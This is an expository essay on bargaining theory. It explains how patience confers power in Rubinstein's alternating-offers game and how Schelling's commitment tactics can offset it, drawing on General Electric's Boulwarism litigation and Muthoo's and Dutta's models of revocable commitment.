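# Commitment tactics against a more patient bargainer

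## Why patience gives bargaining power, and what it means to commit

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics that studies how two sides share a gain that neither can have without the other's consent. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the standard example of a house sale, in which the seller would accept as little as £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, and the two sides bargain over how to divide it.

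For years economists tended to think that the outcome of bargaining depended on "bargaining ability", a phrase that explained very little. Two ideas have since made it more specific. The first is patience, since a side that loses little by waiting can hold out for more. The second is commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, which may help a side that cannot easily wait.

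### Rubinstein's game of alternating offers

The standard account of patience comes from a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players divide a surplus of 1, and one of them proposes a split. The other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer after a fixed interval. They can alternate offers indefinitely, but if they never agree, neither gets anything. Players lose nothing by making an offer, so the only downside of refusing one is the delay.

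Delay hurts because each player prefers a share now to the same share later. The discount rate measures how strong this preference is. To a player with a discount rate of 10% a week, a share that arrives next week is worth roughly 10% less than the same share today. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit that arrives one round later. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, link the two by the formula δ = e^(−ρ), where ρ is the discount rate per round.

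Suppose the patient side discounts at 1% a week and the impatient side at 10%. If they exchange one offer a week, their discount factors are about 0.990 and 0.905.

What they agree on depends on what each could get by refusing. Write x for the patient side's share when the patient side makes the offer, and z for the patient side's share when the impatient side makes it. A patient side that refuses an offer can get x a week later, which is worth 0.990x today. The impatient side therefore offers exactly that much:

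z = 0.990x

An impatient side that refuses can keep 1 − z a week later, which is worth 0.905(1 − z) today, so the patient side has to leave it that amount:

1 − x = 0.905(1 − z)

Each offer leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting. If the proposer offered more, it would give away more than it needed to. If it offered less, the other side would refuse, and the proposer would end up with a smaller share at a later date. The two equations have a single solution, x ≈ 0.914 and z ≈ 0.904. If the patient side opens, the impatient side gets 0.086. It could refuse and get 0.096 next week, but that is worth only 0.086 to it now, so it accepts at once.

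The patient side does slightly better when it speaks first, which looks like an artefact of the weekly timetable. The advantage shrinks as offers come faster. With an offer every day, the patient side gets 0.910 if it opens and 0.908 if its rival does. To find where the two numbers meet, look at the gap between x and z. By the first equation the gap is x times (1 − the patient side's discount factor). By the second it is also (1 − z) times (1 − the impatient side's discount factor). When rounds are very short, 1 minus a discount factor is nearly the discount rate times the length of the round, and x and z merge into one share, s. The length of the round cancels, and what remains is

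(patient side's rate) × s = (impatient side's rate) × (1 − s)

so that

s = (impatient side's rate) / (sum of the two rates)

Each side's share of the surplus is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With rates of 1% and 10%, the more patient side gets 10/11. In Muthoo's house-sale example, a seller with the 1% rate would get about £68,200 from a buyer with the 10% rate who is willing to pay at most £70,000.

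The equation before the formula means that, at the agreed split, both sides lose the same amount from a short delay. One per cent of the patient side's 10/11 and ten per cent of the impatient side's 1/11 are both 1/110 of the surplus per week. At an even split, the impatient side would lose ten times as much from a week's delay as the patient side, so the patient side could profitably hold out for more. Only the ratio of the rates affects the division, so rates of 2% and 20% give the same result.

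Rubinstein also proved that this outcome is the only one that fully rational players can reach if each knows the other's rate. Binmore and colleagues reproduce a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which goes roughly like this. Let M be the most that the patient side could get as proposer in any equilibrium. When the impatient side proposes, the patient side will accept anything above 0.990M, so the impatient side can always secure 1 − 0.990M on its own turn. It will therefore refuse anything below 0.905(1 − 0.990M) when the patient side proposes, which limits M to at most 0.914. The same reasoning shows that the least the patient side could get as proposer is also 0.914, so that must be its share.

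The proof requires a surplus that the players can divide finely. If two equally patient players can split a dollar only into whole cents, and their discount factor per round is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because waiting one round reduces the value of a player's share by less than a cent. Binmore and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because people usually measure money more finely than they measure their own impatience.

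### Where patience comes from, and how far the 10/11 can be trusted

Patience in this sense depends as much on circumstances as on temperament. Muthoo gives the examples of a union with a large strike fund and a firm with a warehouse full of finished goods, both of which can hold out longer in a dispute. Before Britain's confrontation with the miners' union, Margaret Thatcher had the Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal. By contrast, someone who has long been out of work may accept almost any wage. A bargainer can therefore become more patient by building up reserves in advance, though strike funds and stockpiles cost money too.

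The exact figure of 10/11 depends on delay costing each side a percentage of its share. If each week of delay instead cost each side a fixed sum, the side with the lower cost would take the whole surplus or nearly all of it, however small the difference. The risk that talks collapse for some outside reason reduces the patient side's advantage, because it threatens both sides alike. Binmore and colleagues in effect add a steady chance of breakdown to both discount rates. If talks have a 10% chance per week of collapsing and leaving both sides with nothing, the rates of 1% and 10% become 11% and 20%, and the patient side's share drops from 10/11 to 20/31, or about 65%. Patience also helps in laboratory experiments, but real bargainers stay closer to equal splits than the theory predicts. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) found an average advantage below 3.5% of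 the sum at stake.

### The freedom that the result takes for granted

Even with these refinements, the whole result depends on the assumption that both sides remain free to make or accept any offer after any refusal. As Binmore and colleagues write, "Nothing binds the players to offers they have made in the past".

Suppose the impatient side opens by announcing that it will take half or nothing. The patient side refuses and offers 1/11. The announcement has changed neither the value of 1/11 today nor the loss from further delay, so the impatient side accepts. The patient side could foresee this from the start, so the announcement didn't worry it. Repeating a demand doesn't help either, because a record of stubbornness is not evidence of anything in Rubinstein's game. If the equilibrium calls for an even split and one player has asked for 60% in every round so far, the other player still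 expects an even split in the next round.

Game theorists build this into the definition of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans, each of which is the best reply to the other. Such plans can include threats that nobody would want to carry out. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium rules these out by requiring each plan to remain the best choice at every point the game could reach, even points it never does reach. "Half or nothing" fails this test because, when the time comes to carry out the threat, 1/11 is better than nothing.

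Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that without the stricter notion, 10/11 would be one of a great many possible outcomes. If one player could commit to holding out for any given share, the other could do no better than settle for the rest. Binmore and colleagues exclude such commitments because they share Schelling's own doubts about how often bargainers can really make them, and they add that where take-it-or-leave-it positions are realistic, these will be "overwhelmingly important".

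So Schelling influenced both halves of the subject. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the work of Selten and his collaborator John Harsanyi back to Schelling's 1960 book, which showed them that outcomes can depend on whether people can bind themselves. Rubinstein's game is the case in which the players cannot bind themselves.

### What counts as a commitment

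Schelling came to the idea through practical work. He joined the Marshall Plan in 1948 and later spent three years in Washington reviewing foreign aid proposals for the White House. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces the beginnings of the theory to his writing about aid, in which he noted that American negotiators could be more effective when they had less room for manoeuvre. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) then described a class of tactics whose essence is a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

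In bargaining over a surplus, a commitment is a step a bargainer takes that prevents them from later accepting less than a stated share, or penalizes them for doing so. Binmore and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a step the bargainer cannot undo. Muthoo also counts partial commitments, which a bargainer can revoke by accepting a penalty. The wider definition is more useful because few real commitments are absolute.

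In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he really would rather go without the house.

The bet is different from a bluff. A bluffing buyer says that the house is worth only $16,000 to him when it is worth $20,000. If the seller doesn't believe him, he can still raise his offer to $17,000, losing only some dignity. A bluff works only on a seller who has the facts wrong, while the bet works better the more the seller knows about the buyer.

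A commitment is also more than a strong preference. The impatient side may badly want half of the surplus, and think it fair, but still prefer 1/11 to nothing. A buyer could change what he wants, as in Schelling's example of one who likes a house because it is close to his business, and moves the business so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. He would get his price but be no better off, because the house would no longer be worth more to him than he paid. With the bet, the house is still worth $20,000 to him, and only paying more than $16,000 becomes expensive.

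Threats and promises are closely related to commitment. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats both as conditional moves, which concern what one side will do if the other does something first. Threats are awkward because the threatener often doesn't want to carry them out. Muthoo describes an employee on £65,001 a year who demands a rise and threatens to leave for a job that pays £65,000. The employer can ignore this, because the employee would lose by leaving. To make the threat credible, the employee needs a commitment, which is an arrangement made beforehand that would give them a reason to carry it out.

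Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and the person who receives a promise can normally waive it. If the impatient side promised the patient side never to accept less than half, the patient side would immediately release it from the promise and offer 1/11. A commitment to a demand therefore has force only if someone other than the rival, or nobody, can release the bargainer from it.

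The rival also has to see the commitment and believe it, or the bargainer gives up flexibility for nothing. This requirement separates Schelling's sense of commitment from the moral one. Fileva (2012), reviewing Schelling's *Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, imagines that Fred promises to bring home a newspaper so that Jane, who is unwell, need not go out. Jane thinks he is unreliable and goes out to buy one, and Fred then comes home with the paper. He kept his promise, but it failed as strategy because it was meant to change what Jane expected and therefore what she did.

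In the example where one side discounts at 1% a week and the other at 10%, the impatient side gets only 1/11 because the patient side knows that its rival will still be free to accept 1/11 next week, and the week after. Now suppose the impatient side visibly gives up its freedom to accept less than half. The patient side can no longer get a better offer by refusing, however well it can bear the delay. Whether it still gets 10/11 may depend on whether the commitment is absolute or can be broken at a penalty, how long it lasts, and whether the patient side has made a commitment of its own.

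## Irrevocable demands and why they can defeat patience

Schelling wrote his 1956 essay a quarter-century before Rubinstein's game, and he doubted that logic alone could explain why two bargainers settle on one split out of the many that both would accept. If each side knows the other's limits, then at any price at least one of them would have been willing to retreat, and the other knows this. "There is no resting place", he writes. A bargainer finally concedes because he expects the other won't, and the other's firmness depends in turn on his own expectations. Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, takes this indeterminacy to be the essay's main idea and thinks later readers have tended to overlook it.

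Schelling looked for the answer in tactics. If one bargainer visibly can't retreat, both sides know that the other will have to. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he had the idea in graduate school, before his work on foreign aid, while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book he had not read.

### The argument

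The essay is informal, but its central argument seems to need four premises:

1. The demand is binding. The bargainer who makes it can't later accept less, or would lose more by accepting less than by having no agreement at all.
2. The rival sees the demand and understands that it is binding.
3. The demand arrives before the rival has made a binding demand of its own.
4. The demand leaves the rival better off than an impasse would.

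The conclusion is that the rival accepts at once.

Suppose the impatient side, which discounts at 10% a week, commits itself to taking half of the surplus. The patient side, which discounts at 1%, can accept now, accept later or never accept. If it accepts after n weeks, its half is worth this much today:

0.990ⁿ × 0.5

The patient side's payoff is worth 0.5 if it accepts immediately, 0.495 after one week, about 0.45 after ten weeks, and nothing if it never accepts. Its best choice is therefore to accept immediately, as it would be with any discount factor below 1. If it lost nothing from delay, it would do equally well accepting now or later.

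Patience helped in Rubinstein's game because a better agreement was worth waiting for. Once the impatient side has bound itself to a demand, waiting cannot bring a better agreement, and the discount rate only determines how much the patient side would lose by accepting late.

The impatient side has raised its share from 1/11 to 1/2, and so far it has no reason to stop there. If it committed to demanding 0.99, the patient side would have to choose between 0.01 and nothing. The patient side could use the same tactic, but it already expects 10/11 and can gain at most another 1/11. The impatient side can gain up to 10/11, so the power to commit is worth about ten times as much to it.

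### The house bet and the first firm offer

Schelling's buyer, who values a house at $20,000 and bets $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, satisfies the first premise by changing his own incentives. He gains $4,000 if he buys at $16,000, so a forfeit above $4,000 makes any higher price worse for him than losing the house. If he had bet only $3,000, he would still have been willing to pay up to $17,000. A seller who knew this could hold out for nearly that much, and the buyer would pay almost $20,000 in total, including the forfeit.

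With the $5,000 bet in place, the seller must either sell for $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling admits the example is artificial. Whether a buyer can find such a device depends on who the two people are, where they live and whether the courts there enforce bets. The seller might also try to pay the third party to cancel the bet.

To set these practical problems aside, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The buyer then needs no contract. He wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If each knows the other's true limit, bargaining is a race to make the first firm offer, and the loser can only accept or refuse that offer.

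Speaking first brings only a slight advantage in Rubinstein's game, but in the "cross my heart" culture the first speaker can take almost everything, however impatient they are.

Schelling then supposes that only some people belong to the cult that treats "cross my heart" as binding, and that everyone knows who the members are. A member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while a non-member who says "$19,000" is only bargaining, even if he feels just as strongly. The power to commit can therefore be very unequal, and it need not go to the richer or more patient side. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. They have many methods, but most are ambiguous or only occasionally available, so he thought the real questions were empirical ones about who can commit, by what means, and how surely the other side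 will recognise it.

### The last clear chance

Schelling explains commitment using the legal doctrine of "last clear chance." Before a collision, there is usually a moment when one party can no longer prevent it but the other still can, and that other party has the last clear chance to avoid the accident. A bargainer who commits leaves the rival with the last clear chance to avoid an impasse, and makes sure the rival knows it. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop in time, and the other driver sees this, the other has to yield. Similarly, when Congress attaches an unwelcome clause to a bill at the end of a session, the President has to sign the whole bill or lose it.

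In a half-serious footnote, Schelling suggests that right of way might belong to the first driver to become visibly insured against every consequence of a crash. That driver no longer has a reason to avoid one. The second driver can't copy the tactic, because no company would insure him once the first driver has a policy.

Cleverness can be a handicap here, because a negotiator known to weigh every option will find it hard to convince anyone that he would let a good deal go. An obstinate negotiator satisfies the first premise without any bet or contract, because he would not back down even when it was in his interest. He still has to look obstinate, or his rivals will wait for him to come round. In Schelling's example, a stranger on the doorstep who threatens to stab himself unless the householder gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

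### Objections to each premise

Most of the doubts about the first premise concern commitments made only in words. Anyone can call an offer final, and Binmore and colleagues note that the other side may dismiss this as "mere bombast". They also describe Avner Shaked's model of quick telephone deals, in which either player can hang up for good as soon as the other refuses an offer. In some of its equilibria the listener believes that an offer is final, and in others the listener doesn't, so the threat may work or fail with the same players and stakes. A patient rival can also test a doubtful commitment by refusing half of the surplus for a week, which risks only 1% of that half.

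Schelling replies that people can sometimes make it damaging to go back on their word. A loud public demand may be enough if the speaker would suffer an intolerable loss of prestige by retreating, and if everyone would know about it. The demand also needs a rationale. A union would have trouble convincing anyone that it was immovably committed to $2.07½ an hour, because the employer would ask why it couldn't be $2.02¼. If the union commits itself instead to a principle such as profit sharing, and the principle happens to yield $2.07½, its commitment is more convincing. These methods rarely make retreat impossible, so they satisfy the premise only when the bargainer would lose more by giving in than they could possibly gain.

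Because of the second premise, the rival may be able to defend itself by being out of reach. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the family. Schelling notes that a bargainer known to be unavailable for messages may even have the advantage, because others can't deter him from committing himself by telling him about their own commitments. Patience would help with this defence, since ten weeks without contact would reduce the value of the patient side's share by about a tenth and the impatient side's by nearly two-thirds.

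A rival who becomes unreachable, and lets the other side know, may discourage the other side from committing to a demand. Once the other side has bound itself, silence only wastes the surplus. Schelling writes that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with the threat. Likewise, a rival's failure to understand or believe a demand may protect it before the other side commits, but afterwards both sides lose.

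Under the third premise, either side can use the tactic. A patient bargainer who commits first to 10/11 secures its advantage, and if each side sends a binding demand before receiving the other's, they may reach no agreement. The tactic therefore helps whichever side has a way to bind itself and can use it first. An impatient bargainer is in that position only if its circumstances happen to allow it.

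The fourth premise can also fail because the committed bargainer demands too much. Suppose the seller of the house has to repay a $17,000 loan on it and has no other money. Then there is no sale, even if the buyer's bet is genuine and the seller understands it perfectly. Schelling lists this among the general risks of commitment, which can fix a bargainer in a position "beyond the ability of the other to concede". A truly committed bargainer can't then reduce the demand, as an ordinary bargainer could.

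The buyer can ask for less than the maximum, but it is hard to judge how much less if he doesn't know the seller's limit. Suppose the item is worth $20,000 to him, and the lowest price the seller would accept is equally likely to be anything from $12,000 to $20,000. If he commits to $16,000, he gains $4,000 half the time, for an average of $2,000. If he commits to $14,000, he gains $6,000 but succeeds only a quarter of the time, for an average of $1,500. Committing to $18,000 also averages $1,500, because he succeeds three times out of four but gains only $2,000. His best commitment is therefore $16,000, which prevents half of the possible sales even though some price would have suited both sides in practically every case.

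Schelling expects bargainers in this position to begin as usual, each trying to discover the other's limit and misrepresent its own, and to commit once they have learned enough. If the seller would lose a valuable deal because of a mistaken commitment by the buyer, it can be wise for the seller to prove its true limit early, perhaps by showing audited accounts. This makes a mistaken commitment less likely but still possible, since a seller can also get a better offer by successfully exaggerating its limit.

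A rival who is able to accept the demand may still refuse it out of spite or a sense of fairness. Schelling briefly acknowledges this in describing the house bet, which he says defeats the seller "unless the seller is enraged" and keeps the house out of spite. A seller might reasonably resent the bet, since the buyer deliberately made a higher price impossible.

In the running example, suppose the patient side would rather have nothing than accept less than 0.3 of the surplus. A demand of 0.99 would then end in impasse, but the impatient side could commit itself to 0.7 and still get almost eight times the 1/11 it would have got in Rubinstein's game. Resentment limits the demand, but the limit depends on the rival's pride or sense of fairness, not on its discount rate. The patient side would keep its whole advantage only if it would rather have nothing than accept less than 10/11. The greater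 danger is probably that the committed side misjudges how much its rival will tolerate, since pride is even harder to observe than a reservation price.

### General Electric's firm offers

For about twenty years General Electric (GE) tried something close to Schelling's tactic on its own workforce. Judge Irving Kaufman (1969), in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, traces the policy to a 1946 strike that ended with GE giving in, on terms the company later called a "debacle". Vice president Lemuel Boulware urged a new approach, which became known as Boulwarism. GE asked its local managers what the workers wanted, researched the costs, and put together a complete set of proposals. It then advertised these to its employees and the public, much as it advertised its refrigerators, as a "fair, firm offer".

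GE told everyone that it had held nothing back for later haggling. It would change the offer if the union raised facts GE had overlooked, but not merely because the union disagreed or went on strike. It also made substantially the same offer to every union and to non-union employees, so a concession to one group would have been expensive to repeat for the rest. Schelling describes this defence in his essay as the familiar claim that "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else".

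The 1960 negotiations ended up in court. On August 29, GE informally showed its offer to its largest union, the International Union of Electrical Workers (IUE), which represented about 70,000 GE employees. The union asked GE to delay publicity so that GE's position would not freeze before they could discuss changes, but GE agreed to hold most of the publicity back only until it had formally presented the offer the next day. In September and October, a typical employee at some of the larger plants received more than 100 written messages from the company. Before the old contract expired, GE also began paying its proposed 3% raise to employees without a union.

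On September 28 a union negotiator suggested moving some of the money in GE's offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. GE's chief negotiator, Philip Moore, replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The union went on strike on October 2 and gave in on October 22, signing a short agreement before it had seen the full wording of the contract.

This apparent success is weak evidence that commitment can overcome a rival's patience, because GE was probably the more patient side anyway. It had many supervisors and managers who could work through a strike, while the strikers were losing their wages. GE also seems to have succeeded repeatedly. According to the United Electrical Workers (UE), the union from which the IUE had split in 1950, the company "essentially dictated" six national agreements in a row. UE's *The History of the CBC* attributes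 this to disunity among the workers, who by then belonged to more than a dozen feuding unions. Each union would have been in a weak position even against an employer that was free to bargain.

The central legal question was whether GE had bound itself. American law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith but expressly does not require either to make a concession. The IUE complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this duty. In the NLRB's *General Electric Co* (1964), the majority found that GE had bargained in bad faith because the company had withheld information, tried to deal with local branches behind the national negotiators' backs and run a campaign to discredit the union. The majority also objected that GE had "consciously placed itself" where it could not freely consider the union's proposals. One member, Jenkins, agreed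 that GE had broken the law but defended fixed positions as such, pointing out that unions often present employers with standard contracts on much the same basis.

A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in October 1969. Kaufman wrote that employers could still make their best offer first and did not have to haggle. But they could not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about their firmness that they became unable to change position. He thought that GE had been "trapped by its own creation". The court therefore allowed a company to be stubborn, but objected when it deliberately made itself unable to yield, which is the step that Schelling's argument depends on.

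Judge Friendly, who dissented from this part of Kaufman's opinion, doubted that GE had been trapped, because it had changed several terms during the talks, including one that let workers exchange part of a later raise for more holiday. He also worried that the rule would extend to a union that publicly vows to take no less from one employer than it has won from another. Such a union is just as unable to retreat, and nobody had supposed that its vow was illegal. The majority dismissed GE's changes as minor. But if Friendly was right, GE's offer was never fully binding, and the IUE lost in 1960 mainly because it was weaker.

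The unions had meanwhile responded by coordinating their bargaining. VanHofwegen's *General Electric Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* recounts that in 1966, when more than 80 unions represented GE workers, the IUE formed a joint bargaining committee with seven others. In the next round of talks, in 1969, unions sent representatives to one another's negotiations. Time's *Labor's Opening Fight for Higher Wages* reported that GE had offered raises of 6% to 10% in the first year and promised only to reopen talks in the second and third. The unions wanted average raises of 10.8%, 8.3% and 6.5% over the three years. GE did not change its offer, and in late October a dozen unions representing 147,000 workers walked out, one day before the court's decision.

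Time described the strike as "as much ideological as economic", since the unions wanted to end Boulwarism as well as win higher pay. An employer that considers only what its offer is worth to the workers will underestimate how long they might hold out for such a goal. The strike lasted 102 days. UE credits it with better wages, cost-of-living adjustments, paid sick days and improved pensions, and says it forced GE into real bargaining in later years. *GE Has a Better Idea* (1970), published in Fifth Estate, a radical newspaper with little sympathy for either management or conventional unions, called the settlement "anticlimactic" compared with the strike. Even so, GE had given ground on an offer it had presented as firm. Its publicity had made retreat embarrassing and damaging, but after three months of closed plants, continuing would have been worse.

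## Demands that are costly to withdraw: how much commitment offsets how much impatience

Like General Electric, most bargainers who commit themselves can break the commitment if they are willing to accept a loss. The commitment's value then depends on how much they would lose by retreating compared with how much they would lose by waiting.

Schelling's house buyer would forfeit $5,000 for paying even a dollar over his limit. Later models usually assume that the penalty grows with the size of the retreat. A minister, for example, might lose more votes the further she falls short of her promise. In the simplest version, the penalty is a constant k times the amount conceded. With k = 1, a bargainer who demands 0.6 and settles for 0.5 loses 0.1 to the penalty and ends up with 0.4. With k = 10, the penalty would be 1, the whole surplus, so the bargainer would rather have no agreement than settle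 for 0.5.

### Muthoo's revocable commitments

In 1953, John Nash studied a game in which two sides simultaneously demand shares of a surplus. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, neither side gets anything. Demands are final in Nash's game but not binding in Rubinstein's. *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining* (Muthoo 1992) combines the two games in a model where a bargainer can revoke a demand at a cost.

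*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) presents a simpler model with only one round of demands. If the demands conflict, the two sides compromise, and a side that receives less than it demanded incurs its concession cost. Muthoo predicts the compromise with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. This rule approximates the result of further haggling, because two equally patient players in Rubinstein's game reach nearly the same split when they exchange offers quickly. If one side is more patient, a weighted version of the rule approximates the result instead.

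Muthoo proved that, under certain assumptions about the penalties, this game has only one equilibrium. In it, a side's share rises with its own marginal concession cost, the penalty for conceding a little more. A heavy penalty reduces what a side would gain from a compromise, but an impasse still leaves that side with zero. The side therefore has less to lose by holding out, and a compromise has to give it a larger share. The rival foresees this and demands less from the start. The two demands add up to exactly the surplus, so neither side incurs a penalty.

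In the running example, call the patient side's share z₁ and the impatient side's z₂, and their concession costs k₁ and k₂. When the demands just fit, a small cut in a side's share hurts it by 1 + k times the cut, since it loses the cut and pays the penalty as well. The weighted Nash rule balances these losses, measuring each as a fraction of that side's share and weighting it by the other side's discount rate. With penalties proportional to the amount conceded, the result is

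z₂/z₁ = (1%/10%) × (1 + k₂)/(1 + k₁)

If neither side faces a penalty for withdrawing its demand, the impatient side gets 1/11, as in Rubinstein's game. If only the impatient side faces a penalty, its share rises to 1/6 when k₂ = 1 and to half when k₂ = 9. If both sides face equal penalties, these cancel out and the impatient side again gets 1/11.

In his non-technical introduction, Muthoo says more cautiously that the tactic helps only if the penalty for backing down is large enough. He uses Schelling's example of union leaders who stir up their members to expect $2 an hour when the employer intends to offer $1.60. If the leaders could retreat with little penalty, they would probably not get $2. This is compatible with the 1996 model, even though a small penalty helps a little there, because bargainers in that model choose demands that their penalties can support. A union facing a small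 penalty would ask for only slightly more than it could get without one.

Muthoo also describes two governments disputing a piece of territory. One is a minority government in a strong democracy, which would suffer badly if it gave up land it had publicly claimed. The other is unelected and could back down with almost no harm to itself. He expects the minority government to get the better settlement, although it is weaker in most respects.

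### Dutta's game of sticking and conceding

Muthoo's 1996 model resolves conflicting demands by a rule, so the two sides don't decide whether to back down. Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012) replaced the rule with a single decision to stick or concede. If both sides stick, they reach an impasse, so patience plays no part. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) then let the bargaining continue indefinitely, so that patience and concession costs work against each other.

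Each week of the later game has up to three steps:

1. Both sides announce demands at the same time.
2. If the demands fit within the surplus, each side receives what it demanded and the game ends.
3. If they don't fit, both sides decide, again at the same time, whether to stick or concede. A side that concedes takes what the other's demand leaves and pays k times the amount it has conceded. If both stick, they start again the following week with new demands.

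How firmly a side is committed depends partly on its rival's demand, because a larger demand raises the penalty for conceding. Suppose the patient side demands 0.90 and k₁ = 10. If the impatient side demands 0.20, the two demands exceed the surplus by 0.10. The patient side could concede and take 0.80, but it would incur a penalty of 10 × 0.10 = 1, so it sticks to its demand. If the impatient side demands only 0.1005, the excess is 0.0005 and the penalty is 0.005, which is less than the patient side would lose by waiting a week.

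Dutta first shows that neither side ever concedes in equilibrium. A side that expected to concede would do better to make the smaller demand at the start and avoid the penalty. Each week therefore ends either with demands that add up to exactly the surplus or with both sides sticking. If the two sides never expect any delay, the shares they can agree on must satisfy

[(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂)] × [k₂/(1 + k₁)] ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ [(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂)] × [(1 + k₂)/k₁]

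where δ₁ and δ₂ are the weekly discount factors of the patient and impatient sides. Every split of the surplus within these bounds is a possible equilibrium.

### Where the two bounds come from

Suppose both sides expect to agree on the split z₁ and z₂ this week, or next week if this week's talks fail. The impatient side considers asking for slightly more, z₂ + e. This will succeed if the patient side would rather concede than wait and the impatient side would rather wait than back down.

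By conceding, the patient side would lose e from its share and pay a penalty of k₁e. By waiting a week, it would lose a fraction 1 − δ₁ of its share. It therefore concedes if

(1 + k₁)e < (1 − δ₁)z₁

If the impatient side backed down instead, it would receive its original z₂, less a penalty of k₂e. A week's wait would cost it (1 − δ₂)z₂. It therefore sticks, whatever it expects the patient side to do, if

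k₂e > (1 − δ₂)z₂

The number e must be small enough to meet the first condition but large enough to meet the second. If some e meets both, the impatient side can force a concession, so the expected split cannot be an equilibrium. No such e exists when (1 − δ₂)z₂/k₂ ≥ (1 − δ₁)z₁/(1 + k₁), which rearranges to the lower bound on z₂/z₁. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the upper bound, which prevents the patient side from forcing a concession by raising its own demand.

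If k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 100, and both sides expect Rubinstein's split of 10/11 and 1/11, each side loses about 0.0091 from a week's delay. Now suppose the impatient side asks for an extra 0.0005. The patient side would lose only 0.0055 by conceding, so it concedes. The impatient side would incur a penalty of 0.05 for backing down, so it holds to its demand. Rubinstein's split therefore cannot last.

The impatient side could not have jumped straight to half. With an extra 0.4, the patient side would have lost far too much by conceding, and both would have stuck to their demands. But the impatient side could force a small concession from any split that gave it less than about 48%. Both sides can work this out in advance, so they avoid demands that would lead to such a split.

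The calculation assumed that both sides expect the same split next week. Dutta removes this assumption with an argument like Shaked and Sutton's proof for Rubinstein's game. The argument starts from the best share the patient side could get in any equilibrium without delay. Any other split next week would be worse for the patient side and better for the impatient side. That would make the patient side more willing to concede and the impatient side more willing to stick to its demand, so the impatient side could still force the concession.

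The bounds differ because of the 1 in 1 + k. A side that gives in to a raised demand loses part of its share and incurs a penalty, while a side that withdraws its own raised demand returns to its original share and incurs only the penalty. This gives a slight advantage to whichever side is defending the expected split. When k is large, the 1 makes little difference and the bounds are nearly equal.

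### How much concession cost offsets a tenfold difference in patience

In the running example, the weekly discount factors are 0.99 for the patient side and 0.90 for the impatient side, so a week's delay reduces the value of their shares by 1% and 10% respectively. The first fraction in Dutta's formula is 0.1. The table shows the range of shares the impatient side can get in equilibria without delay.

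| Patient side's k₁ | Impatient side's k₂ | Impatient side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% to 52% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8% to 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 8% to 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 48% to 50% |
| 100 | 100 | about 9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90% to 99% |

When both concession costs are 10, the impatient side does about as well as in Rubinstein's game. Raising its own cost to 100 gets it roughly half the surplus. If the patient side's cost is then cut to almost zero, the impatient side gets at least 90%, nearly the reverse of the split in Rubinstein's game.

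As both costs grow with their ratio fixed, the bounds close in on a single value:

z₂/z₁ = [(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂)] × (k₂/k₁)

A side that is ten times less patient therefore needs ten times the other side's concession cost to reach an even split, and a side that is 50 times less patient needs 50 times the cost. The length of a round makes little difference, because with short rounds the first fraction is the ratio of the two discount rates.

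Commitment offsets impatience at this rate only when both concession costs are high. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 1, the impatient side's concession cost is still ten times its rival's, but the formula guarantees it a share of only 8%, slightly less than it gets in Rubinstein's game, though it could get as much as 67%. When penalties are small, both sides can back down from slightly excessive demands, so the outcome depends largely on which side each expects to give way.

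The argument depends on very small retreats, like the 0.0005 in the example, so a cost of k = 100 is less extreme than it sounds, even though conceding 1% of the surplus would bring a penalty as large as the whole surplus. Dutta shows that, in the high-cost limit, only the penalties for very small concessions affect the split. A politician who has promised not to give up an inch of territory may suffer almost as much for a small concession as for a moderate one, which makes her commitment very strong for this purpose, even if the most she can lose is one election.

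The patient side can also use the tactic. If it raises its concession cost from 10 to 100 to match its rival's, the impatient side's share drops from about half to 9%. The impatient side therefore needs a source of concession costs that its rival cannot easily copy. Dutta mentions voters who punish politicians for backing down, and loss of face, which can vary with social position. For example, the same retreat might humiliate a man more than a woman, or the reverse, depending on local gender norms. These costs come from a bargainer's circumstances, which may explain why they can be so unequal.

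### The penalty compared with the stakes

Concession costs have to be large compared with what the bargainer stands to gain. In an example that Dutta takes from the game theorist Ehud Kalai, two equally patient players with equally high concession costs divide 100 chips. If both can exchange each chip for $1, they split them evenly. If player 1 can exchange each chip for $3, player 1 gets 25 chips and player 2 gets 75, so each receives $75.

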